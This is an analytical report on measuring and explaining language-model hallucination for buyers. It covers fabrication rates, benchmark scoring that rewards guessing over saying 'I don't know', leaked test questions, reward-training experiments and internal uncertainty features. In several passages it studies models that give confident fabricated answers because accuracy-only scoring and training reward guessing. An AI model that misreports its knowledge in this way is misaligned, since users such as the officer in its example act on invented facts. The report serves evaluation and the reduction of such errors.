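
Real models differ in this way too. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about particular entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a matching description for 38.80 per cent of the entities. Llama hallucinated on 30.00 per cent and Gemma on 58.67 per cent, and they abstained on the rest. Each model failed to describe 61.2 per cent of the entities, so Llama fabricated in roughly 49 per cent of its failures and Gemma in roughly 96 per cent.

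Jackson and colleagues directly report a similar figure, the "hallucination rate", which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all answers that are not fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. This is close to f, although it also counts slips on questions the model could have answered. Grok 4 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, both answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64 and 81 per cent respectively. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 per cent correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26 per cent. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22 per cent of all questions, compared with about 49 per cent for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 answered far more questions correctly.

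This gap between knowledge and restraint persists in newer models. According to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the same test when it came out in 2026, at 57 per cent with its top reasoning setting. One setting lower, its hallucination rate was 85.53 per cent, compared with 36.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Some models now hallucinate much less. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, lists a hallucination rate of 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Versions of Claude hold its top three places for accuracy, led by Claude Fable 5.1 at 68 per cent.

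A test team can estimate f without access to a model's internals, as long as it records abstentions separately from errors. In the invented test, A made 9 errors among the 10 questions it did not answer correctly, so its f is 90 per cent. B made 9 errors among 30, so its f is 30 per cent. A team that counted every abstention as an error would report error rates of 10 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B, which would make B, the more cautious model, look three times worse.

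### Why well-documented questions hide the fabrication rate

People who write test questions usually start from a document because they need an approved answer. Every question therefore has an answer, and if the document is public, the model may well have learned it in training. Both facts make u small. When u is close to zero, the error rate is too, whatever the value of f.

Suppose a team asks 300 questions about well-known regulations and the model cannot answer 6 of them. If it fabricates answers 90 per cent of the time when it cannot answer, it would make five or six errors. If it does so 30 per cent of the time, it would make about two. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. A perfect score is no better evidence of the fabrication rate. By the rule of three, it limits the share of all questions that get a fabricated answer to about 1 per cent, but the model could still be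 unable to answer one question in 100 and fabricate an answer every time.

Question writers cannot easily solve this by choosing questions that look difficult to them. When NIST analysed the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, the writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. As a result, a model with 39 per cent accuracy left about 3,660 questions for estimating its hallucination rate. The mix of questions also affects comparisons over time. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' overall scores fell even though the models had not changed.

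Even a hard test measures f only for its own kind of question and instructions. The questions in *AA-Omniscience* all have answers, and the instructions invite models to answer "I don't know". Because f can change with the wording of a question and the pressure in a task, a fabrication rate from that test may not hold for an officer who asks about a missing paragraph and demands a number. If B's rate doubled in the field to 60 per cent, B would err on 30 per cent of questions, still fewer than A. At 90 per cent, it would be no better than A.

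### Grading mistakes and leaked questions

Larger samples do not correct grading mistakes. Suppose a grader rejects 2 per cent of right answers and accepts 5 per cent of wrong ones, and a chatbot gives 10 wrong answers in 1,000. The grader would flag about 20 of the 990 right answers and 9 or 10 of the wrong ones. The reported error rate would be 2.9 per cent, almost three times the true 1 per cent. With a true rate of 9 per cent, the same grader would report about 10.4 per cent. Grading mistakes therefore inflate the error rate proportionally more for accurate systems, including those a buyer is most likely to accept.

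Jackson and colleagues chose their grading model because it agreed with human graders more closely than three others they tried. They do not report how often it still disagreed with them. They acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may favour related models.

Abstentions are especially hard to grade. For *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks about things that do not exist, researchers read 64 replies counted as abstentions. In 23 of them, the model declined the question but made specific claims about related subjects. Of the 64, 11 (17.2 per cent) contained false information. A chatbot might tell the officer that it cannot find the waiver paragraph, then cite a neighbouring paragraph that does not exist either.

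This affects cautious models more, because they abstain more. If 17.2 per cent of B's abstentions on the invented test contained a falsehood, and a stricter grader counted those as errors, B's error rate would rise from 9 to about 13 per cent and its f from 30 to about 42 per cent. A's figures would hardly change, because it abstained only once in 100 answers. The percentage is only a rough guide, since the sample of 64 is small and comes from one unusual kind of question, but it is still a good reason for a test team to read some of the abstentions itself.

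A model may also answer a test question from memory if the question and its answer were in its training text. This leak lowers u on the test but not in the field, so the test again makes the model look safer than it is. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new NIST programme that, for this reason, does not expose models to its test data in advance.

Jackson and colleagues released only 10 per cent of their questions, which also makes it possible to check for memorisation. A model that had memorised the public questions should score higher on them than on the private ones. When the October 2026 version launched, Artificial Analysis compared the two groups across 86 models and found that scores on the public questions were on average 0.2 points lower, on a scale from −100 to 100. This is good evidence that the public release did not inflate scores in general. However,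 an individual model could still have gained from the release without much effect on the average, and the comparison would not detect a leak of both groups. An Army team that used the same 300 questions to accept every new version of a chatbot would also risk an undetected leak if the supplier ever saw them.

### Three objections

Both descriptions of hallucination, as a defect and as a tendency, use rates, but they take them over different groups of questions. The fabrication rate, f, covers only questions the model cannot answer, whereas the error rate covers all questions and so changes whenever the mix of easy and impossible ones changes. A team has to estimate f from a sample, and the interval around the estimate is wide because only the questions the model cannot answer count. In the invented test of 100 questions, the Wilson interval for the fabrication rate runs from about 60 to 98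 per cent for A and from about 17 to 48 per cent for B. Where the field has the same mix of questions as the test, the ordinary error rate is enough, and the two descriptions differ only in name.

Engineers have long known that a pump's failure rate depends on load and temperature, and they test it under the conditions in which the pump will operate. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on NIST's draft guide, likewise calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and asks NIST to make reliability a separate objective of evaluation. The u × f formula fits this approach, with "the model lacks the answer" as the condition that matters.

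But that condition is harder to observe than temperature. A question about a missing paragraph looks like any other question, and one that A cannot answer may be easy for B. The Department of Defense guidebook says ordinary methods are enough for AI that follows rules written by people, which it calls "just software", but not for machine learning. Reliability engineering has the right method, but a team will apply it to fabrication only if its test plan includes questions the model cannot answer. The guidebook warns that a good average can hide bad behaviour, but that general warning does not provide those questions.

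The buyer objects that an officer who acts on a wrong paragraph suffers the same harm whether the model fabricated it or copied a misprint, so the buyer needs to know how often the system fails and can leave the reasons to researchers. This is right for a narrow and stable use. If the chatbot will only receive questions like those in the test, A is the better choice because it makes as many errors as B but answers 20 more questions in every 100 correctly.

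But the buyer needs the failure rate in the field and cannot measure it before the purchase. The buyer can estimate it from a guess at the field value of u and a measured value of f, without a theory of why the model fabricates. If half the field questions are beyond both models, choosing B over A turns 30 wrong answers in every 100 questions into abstentions and loses no correct answers. B is then the better buy if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

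Some buyers will not accept a model that abstains often. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93 per cent of the questions, and an officer refused that often might well stop using the system. A buyer who asked for accuracy, error rate and abstention rate together could take that risk into account, and could also calculate f by dividing the number of errors by the number of responses that were not correct.

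## How training and scoring reward guessing

How often a model fabricates depends partly on how its developers trained and scored it. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang give the fullest account of this, in a September 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in April 2026. In addition to the pretraining theorem mentioned earlier, they argue that later training could remove the errors pretraining leaves, but that the usual tests score a guess higher than "I don't know". Their argument is about incentives, and the best evidence for it comes from other researchers' experiments.

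### Writing statements and judging them

The theorem links the task of writing valid statements to the task of judging whether a statement is valid. A pretrained model that would do badly at judging must also make errors when it writes.

Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training text contains only valid ones. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, as common relative to one another as in the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test without further training, because it already gives every text a probability. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the model's verdict counts as "valid". Otherwise it counts as "error". The theorem is:

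err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of the judging test that the model gets wrong. |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. For all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and in the source of the training text.

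The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. If the model gives a false text a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, it writes that text at least that often. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing error as to the judging error. If the model gives a valid text a probability below the threshold, it misjudges that text as false. When δ is small, the model gives the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as the training source does. The valid texts among them can have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest falls on errors.

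In a birthday example, the bound nearly equals the model's actual error rate. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday, and the only valid reply is the right date. The model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore classifies every date as an error and gets the valid half of the test wrong, so err_iiv is ½. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.73 per cent.

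If "I don't know" is also a valid reply, a model that always gives it makes no errors. But it puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in this example's training text, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. The theorem therefore allows for models that do not hallucinate, provided they are badly calibrated in this sense. The OpenAI preprint describes one, a program that answers from a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

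Pretraining pushes models away from that solution because it rewards them for matching the training text. If δ were not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by some factor would improve the match, so a model that has finished learning should have a δ close to zero. OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 fits this, showing that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

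### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a pretrained model will hallucinate about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies and 200 are the only one of their species, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, the share of training facts that appear exactly once indicates how many facts of that kind are missing from the training data. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20 per cent of birthdays.

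The number of once-mentioned birthdays indicates how many others the training text left out, and the model can only guess those. The model may have memorised all the once-mentioned ones.

The full result includes several corrections. With at least 99 per cent probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples that are the only one to answer their question, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. The correction for N is large unless N is very large. If sr is 20 per cent and N is one million, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8 per cent, even with δ at zero. At 100 million examples it is about 18 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the estimate is nearly the best possible, because a simple method that memorises every fact it has seen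 and guesses evenly among the rest would make hardly more errors than sr.

The proof assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated to each other. Many facts are easier to guess than this implies. For example, a person's name may give a clue to their nationality. Other facts are harder than the formula implies. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, on web pages and in other works' references, so few should be singletons, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles poorly compared with a database.

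A poor model can cause errors even where a pattern exists. Early language models predicted each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", because the pronoun that determines the answer comes earlier than those two words. If both versions are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. A modern example is counting letters. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out before answering and counts correctly.

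Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory (2024) defined truth more narrowly. According to *Innovation* (2026), a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated under that definition whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, and the theory did not include questions from users. The *Nature* version adds questions and abstention, so it can describe the officer who asks about a missing paragraph, where the valid replies would be "there is no such paragraph" and "I don't know". The formula for facts seen once does not cover that case, because it assumes that every question has a right answer.

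### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers use post-training partly to reduce hallucination, so the pretraining result cannot explain why chatbots still invent answers. Kalai and colleagues look to scoring for an explanation. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing scores better however small p is. On 1,000 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that guesses will get about three right and 997 wrong, and it will outscore a model that answers "I don't know".

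"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. They include the science questions of GPQA, the programming tasks of SWE-bench and the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user, which probably includes an abstention, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some hallucinations.

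*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. SimpleQA has three grades (correct, incorrect and not attempted), and the paper describes the ideal model as one that does not attempt a question when it is not confident. Others often report only accuracy, which does not distinguish wrong answers from unattempted questions. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with the question alone and then with an added instruction that only correct answers would earn credit.

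| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | No penalty for errors | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | No penalty for errors | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given only the question, o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. Dividing errors by all responses that were not correct, as in the preceding section, gives about 97 per cent for o4-mini and 25 per cent for GPT-5-mini. An earlier run that OpenAI published showed the same pattern, with slightly different figures (24 per cent correct and 75 per cent wrong for o4-mini, 22 and 26 for GPT-5-mini).

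Adding one instruction raised GPT-5-mini's figure from 25 to 98 per cent. Its knowledge had not changed, but its accuracy rose above o4-mini's because some of the extra guesses were right. Test designers sometimes raise the fabrication rate on purpose. The prompt in Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a revised version of the test, includes the line "This is a guessing game, not a test" and states that errors carry no penalty. This allows a fair comparison of what models know, but it removes information about abstention that a buyer would need.

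### Putting a price on wrong answers

A test designer can change the incentive by subtracting L points for each wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and zero for an abstention. A model whose chance of being right is p then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)L

from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call that threshold t. To make a model answer only when it is more than t likely to be right, the designer solves t = L/(1 + L) for L:

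L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent. (The preprint mistakenly prints 2 for the 75 per cent threshold.) A designer can get the same effect by giving one point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and nothing for an error.

Taking off marks for wrong answers is an old idea, used in some national examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, and they call such a question an open rubric. Without one, it is unclear whether an error is harmless, as in a quiz, or serious, as with a lift's capacity limit. A model with a fixed level of caution will therefore do well under some hidden scoring rules and badly under others. If the prompt states the rule, the same model can do well under all of them by guessing when errors carry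 no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is large.

Penalties affect the choice between the invented models A and B less than one might expect. The table gives their scores per 100 questions.

| Questions | Model | Correct | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | A | 90 | 9 | 90 | 81 | 63 |
| Test | B | 70 | 9 | 70 | 61 | 43 |
| Field | A | 50 | 45 | 50 | 5 | −85 |
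| Field | B | 50 | 15 | 50 | 35 | 5 |

On the test, A stays 20 points ahead at every penalty, because both models make nine errors and lose the same amount. The penalty counts against A's extra guessing only in the field, where half the questions are ones that neither model can answer. A test team that adds a penalty to a set of well-documented questions will still prefer the model that guesses more. The test also needs enough questions that the models cannot answer.

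The penalty affects whether abstaining would improve A's score. If A's developer trained it to abstain instead of making those nine errors, its test score would rise from 63 to 90 at L = 3 but would not rise at L = 0. With real models, the score at L = 0 would usually fall, because some of the guesses they gave up would have been right.

### Four models and a consistency check

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage a developer to adopt a remedy for hallucination, in this case a simple consistency check. In February 2026 they put the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they agreed and replied "I don't know" if they didn't.

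The researchers first scored answers to the questions alone, then repeated the experiment with the rubric in the prompt at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives average scores per question, without and with the remedy.

| Model | No rubric, L = 0 | No rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
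| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. The score at L = 1 is accuracy minus the error rate, so subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rate. For GPT-5, the check cut errors from about 44 to 14 per cent of questions but lowered accuracy by 7 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

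With an open rubric, the remedy improved all four models' scores at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, the instructions tell the model never to abstain, so the researchers used a different remedy and had the model choose the better of its two answers. The gains in the third column therefore come from a second attempt at the question and don't show that a remedy based on abstention can work under an accuracy test.

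At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong, although the prompt made answering worthwhile only above 75 per cent confidence. At a penalty of 9, more than a tenth were wrong. In all but one case the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. The whole experiment cost $2,779, which would be modest in most test budgets.

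### Evidence from training

None of this shows that scoring caused the habit of guessing. The theorem is about idealised pretrained models, and the case study changed the prompts of finished models without training any. In a December 2025 talk about the OpenAI preprint, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". OpenAI concedes in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Testing the link directly would require training models under different rewards and comparing their behaviour.

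Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer earned one point and anything else earned nothing. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, such as a word problem with a necessary number removed. Training reduced abstention by more than 80 per cent in some cases, and the trained models abstained on between 0 and 16 per cent of these questions.

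The researchers repeated the training after replacing a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had abstained on at most 1 per cent of each unanswerable set, now abstained on 70 to 79 per cent. One of those sets consisted of factual questions, so the effect extended beyond mathematics. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed on the mathematical sets. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by no more than 5 points on four test sets and by up to 10 on a fifth, which has only 40 problems.

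This is good evidence that training can remove abstention and restore it, but weaker evidence about scoring, because the second round of training changed the problems as well as the reward. The models may have stopped abstaining in the first round simply because none of the problems called for it. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the rewritten problems and found that about 13 per cent did not meet their standard for being unanswerable.

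*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. It reports on the same models trained by the same method under two reward schemes. In the binary scheme, a right answer earned +1 and any other response, including an abstention, earned −1. The ternary scheme changed the reward for an abstention to 0, which makes the scheme equivalent to a penalty of L = 1. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, answered without retrieval. The last column shows errors as a share of all responses that were not correct, including abstentions.

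| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, if not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ternary | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 99% |
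| Qwen2.5-7B | Ternary | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 16% |

The training method explains why the difference is so large. For each question the model produces a group of replies, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one false answer. Under the binary scheme both score −1, so training favours neither. Under the ternary scheme the abstention scores 0 and the average is −0.5, so training favours the abstention. If the group also contains a right answer, the binary scheme discourages the abstention as strongly as the false answer. An abstention can never score above average under the binary scheme, so training never favours it.

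Wei and colleagues also trained the models to imitate correct answers, with no score for guessing. The models again stopped abstaining, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 75.2 per cent of the questions wrongly. Accuracy scoring is therefore enough to teach a model to guess, but a model can also learn this from examples that always give an answer.

Both experiments sort replies into answers and abstentions, which leaves out degrees of confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) is part of a body of work that trains models to reason about their uncertainty and express it more finely. Glenn Brier's scoring rule for weather forecasts, published in 1950, shows how a score can reward this. The penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On questions that a model gets right 30 per cent of the time, it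 receives a lower average penalty for stating 30 per cent (0.21) than for stating 100 per cent (0.70).

### Gaps in the argument and other explanations

The training experiments show what happens when a developer trains directly on accuracy, but they used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Kalai and colleagues' argument also depends on public leaderboards leading commercial developers to train or select their models for accuracy. They assert that developers optimise for such scores throughout development, which is plausible, but they give no evidence from inside a company.

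Their own figures show that a developer can resist the incentive to guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstained on 63 per cent of SimpleQA questions, while most leaderboards still rewarded guessing. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and their explanation puts much of the responsibility on tests that the whole field shares, but a company that chooses its own training rewards is also partly responsible.

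Hu and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which a model has the facts it needs but follows a stronger association to the wrong answer. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. Across 2,925 questions, the error rates of eight commercial model set-ups ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent. The models made many of these errors despite answering correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. In a second test of 500 everyday choices, each with a tempting option that could not work, error rates ranged from 3.6 per cent for Gemini to 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek.

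These tests force a choice between two options, so they can't show whether a model would have abstained. Their mathematical account also assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the model's preference between the two candidates once they have been named. This is a strong assumption, since the models usually chose correctly. Still, the results point to a kind of error that penalties may not prevent. A penalty discourages a model from answering when its confidence is low, but if a misleading association makes it confident in the wrong scientist, answering still looks worthwhile at L = 3.

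Other theoretical work, which the OpenAI preprint cites, finds that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the range of valid output. This agrees with the experiments, in which better abstention usually meant losing some correct answers. It suggests that a buyer should expect some loss of this kind from a model that abstains more, however it is scored.

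Open rubrics have a practical weakness, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because people seldom state a penalty when they ask a question. The officer who wants the fuel waiver paragraph will not add that a wrong answer loses three points, and a model that abstains well when the prompt mentions a penalty may guess when it doesn't. A test without a rubric is closer to ordinary use, but the evaluator has to decide how heavily to penalize errors, and developers may disagree. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also ignores how serious an error is and whether the model hedged.

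### What a buyer rewards

A buyer who chooses models by accuracy creates the same incentive as a leaderboard. If two models know the same amount, the one that guesses more will score higher, so a supplier competing on that score has no reason to train its model to abstain. The buyer will select the model that guesses more even if scoring had nothing to do with why it guesses.

The three reference sets from CDAO's toolkit, MMLU, SQuAD and HotpotQA, are not among the ten benchmarks in the paper's survey. The nearest match is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It is multiple choice and gives no credit for "I don't know". Wei and colleagues tested their models on four sets, including HotpotQA. Without retrieval, the binary version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 40.2 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly and 59.8 per cent wrongly, while the ternary version answered 33.2 per cent correctly and 18.9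 per cent wrongly. A project leader who compared the two by accuracy on HotpotQA would have chosen the binary version, even though it gave wrong answers about three times as often.

A buyer can avoid this by deciding how heavily to penalize a wrong answer before comparing scores, and could also state that penalty in the questions of an acceptance test. On SimpleQA without a rubric, o4-mini gets 4.6 points more accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes 56 points more errors, so it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a twelfth of the credit for a right one. Few military uses would justify so small a penalty. If the penalty is three times the credit (L = 3), GPT-5-mini scores −46 per 100 questions and o4-mini −210. SimpleQA's questions were chosen because they were hard for an earlier model, so both models might do better on Army regulations. But if an office's own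 questions produced scores like these, it would be better off using neither model.

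## What a model registers about its own uncertainty

A reward for abstention can teach a model to abstain on the right questions only if something in the model differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that such a difference exists. With the ternary reward, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on almost half the questions, but its accuracy was only about 6 points lower than with the binary reward. If it had abstained at random, its accuracy would have been about 18 points lower.

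Researchers have looked for signs of uncertainty by asking a model the same question more than once and comparing its answers, and by examining the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Both methods find such signs for some errors but not all, and the signs often have no visible effect on the reply.

### Four routes to one invented paragraph

The officer's chatbot could have invented its paragraph number in several ways. It may have had no sign of uncertainty. In that case, the question resembled many others about regulations, the model computed a likely number, and nothing in its calculations or other answers would have distinguished that number from a real one.

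Alternatively, there may have been a sign of uncertainty that did not appear in the answer. The model's calculations may have differed from those for a real paragraph, or a second attempt may have produced a different number, but the officer saw only one confident sentence.

The model may also have been able to answer correctly. In that case, a different wording of the question would have produced "there is no such paragraph", and this wording happened to produce a number.

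Finally, the reply may contradict the model's other answers. Whenever someone asks neutrally whether the regulation has a paragraph on fuel waivers, the model's answer is no, but when the officer asks for a memo citing the authority for a waiver, the draft cites such a paragraph.

These categories overlap, since a contradiction also requires that the right answer was available. *HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations similarly, by whether the model's parameters contain the necessary information and how certain the model is. The officer sees the same false number in each case, but the fixes differ. A developer can train the model to abstain when there is a sign of uncertainty, or add software that blocks the answer. If there is no sign, the fix has to come from outside the model, for example from the text of the regulation.

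### Disagreement between repeated answers

The best-known output test comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They ask a model the same question ten times, group the answers by meaning and measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. A second language model makes these judgements. The measure is

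semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c and the sum runs over all the meanings that appeared. In the simplest version, p(c) is just the share of the answers with that meaning.

Suppose a test team asks the chatbot the waiver question ten times, and it cites paragraph 4-12 five times, 4-11 three times and 6-3 twice. The semantic entropy is 1.03. Ten different paragraphs would give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, and the same paragraph every time would give zero. The team would set a limit and treat any answer with entropy above it as suspect.

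Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions. They scored it by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Measuring variation in the wording, without grouping answers by meaning, scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. A classifier they trained on the model's internal numbers scored 0.687, so in this comparison access to the internals gave no advantage over asking the same question repeatedly.

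The method also worked on GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available at the time. The researchers had it write biographies of 21 little-known people, split them into 150 claims, turned each claim back into questions and compared the new answers. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

The method can group answers incorrectly. Asked when a television service launched, a model answered "1998" in some attempts and "1 October 1998" in others. The method counted these as two meanings and flagged a correct answer. A similar problem could arise if the chatbot cited a chapter in one reply and a paragraph of that chapter in the next.

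A more serious limitation is that semantic entropy detects only errors that vary between answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues call these confabulations, a narrower use of the word than NIST's and almost the opposite of Kim and colleagues'. Farquhar warned in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement that the method would not catch a model's consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are "confident and systematic".

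The researchers left SQuAD's unanswerable questions out of their test because they thought that questions written to induce mistakes do not in practice produce arbitrary answers. The waiver question presupposes a waiver paragraph, so it may well work the same way and lead the model to give the same plausible but wrong number every time. The score of 0.790 therefore provides little evidence about missing paragraphs.

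Newer models also make consistent mistakes. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran a small consistency check, related to semantic entropy, that exposes errors through disagreement between a model's answers. Without a rubric, the check missed roughly a third of GPT-5's errors and about the same proportion of Gemini 3 Pro's and Grok 4's. Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer errors, but the check missed around two-thirds of them.

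### Internal features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Because these lists are hard to interpret directly, researchers train a second program, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many of these entries, which researchers call features, correspond to something a person can name, such as a city or a tone of voice.

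Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal features that separate names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They asked two small Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They compared features by the difference between the shares of known and unknown names that activated them. The best features activated almost exclusively for one group, across all four kinds of name. The feature for unknown names activated for an invented player called Wilson Brown and for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

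A feature could go along with unfamiliar names without influencing the reply. To test this, the researchers changed the activations while the chat version of the model was running, by the rule

new activations = old activations + αd

where d is the direction that corresponds to the feature and α sets the strength. They used 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller model refuse almost all of them. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced them only slightly on average, but it did lead the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. With the unknown-name feature turned up, the model refused a question about a famous player.

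This is strong evidence that the feature helps determine whether a model abstains, because the experiment altered the feature, which changed the behaviour, and compared this with altering randomly chosen features. However, the alterations were large, about twice the normal size of the activations, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The same work contains direct evidence that a model can register uncertainty without showing it in its answer. Ferrando and colleagues compared the questions that a small Gemma chat model answered correctly with those it answered wrongly, excluding any it refused. One feature, active before the answer began, separated the two groups with a score of 0.732 on the scale used for semantic entropy. The feature was more active before wrong answers, and in ordinary text it responds to phrases about undisclosed or unknown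 information. Asking the model directly was not much help either, since Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" when asked "Are you sure you know" a given name, even for names it had no facts about.

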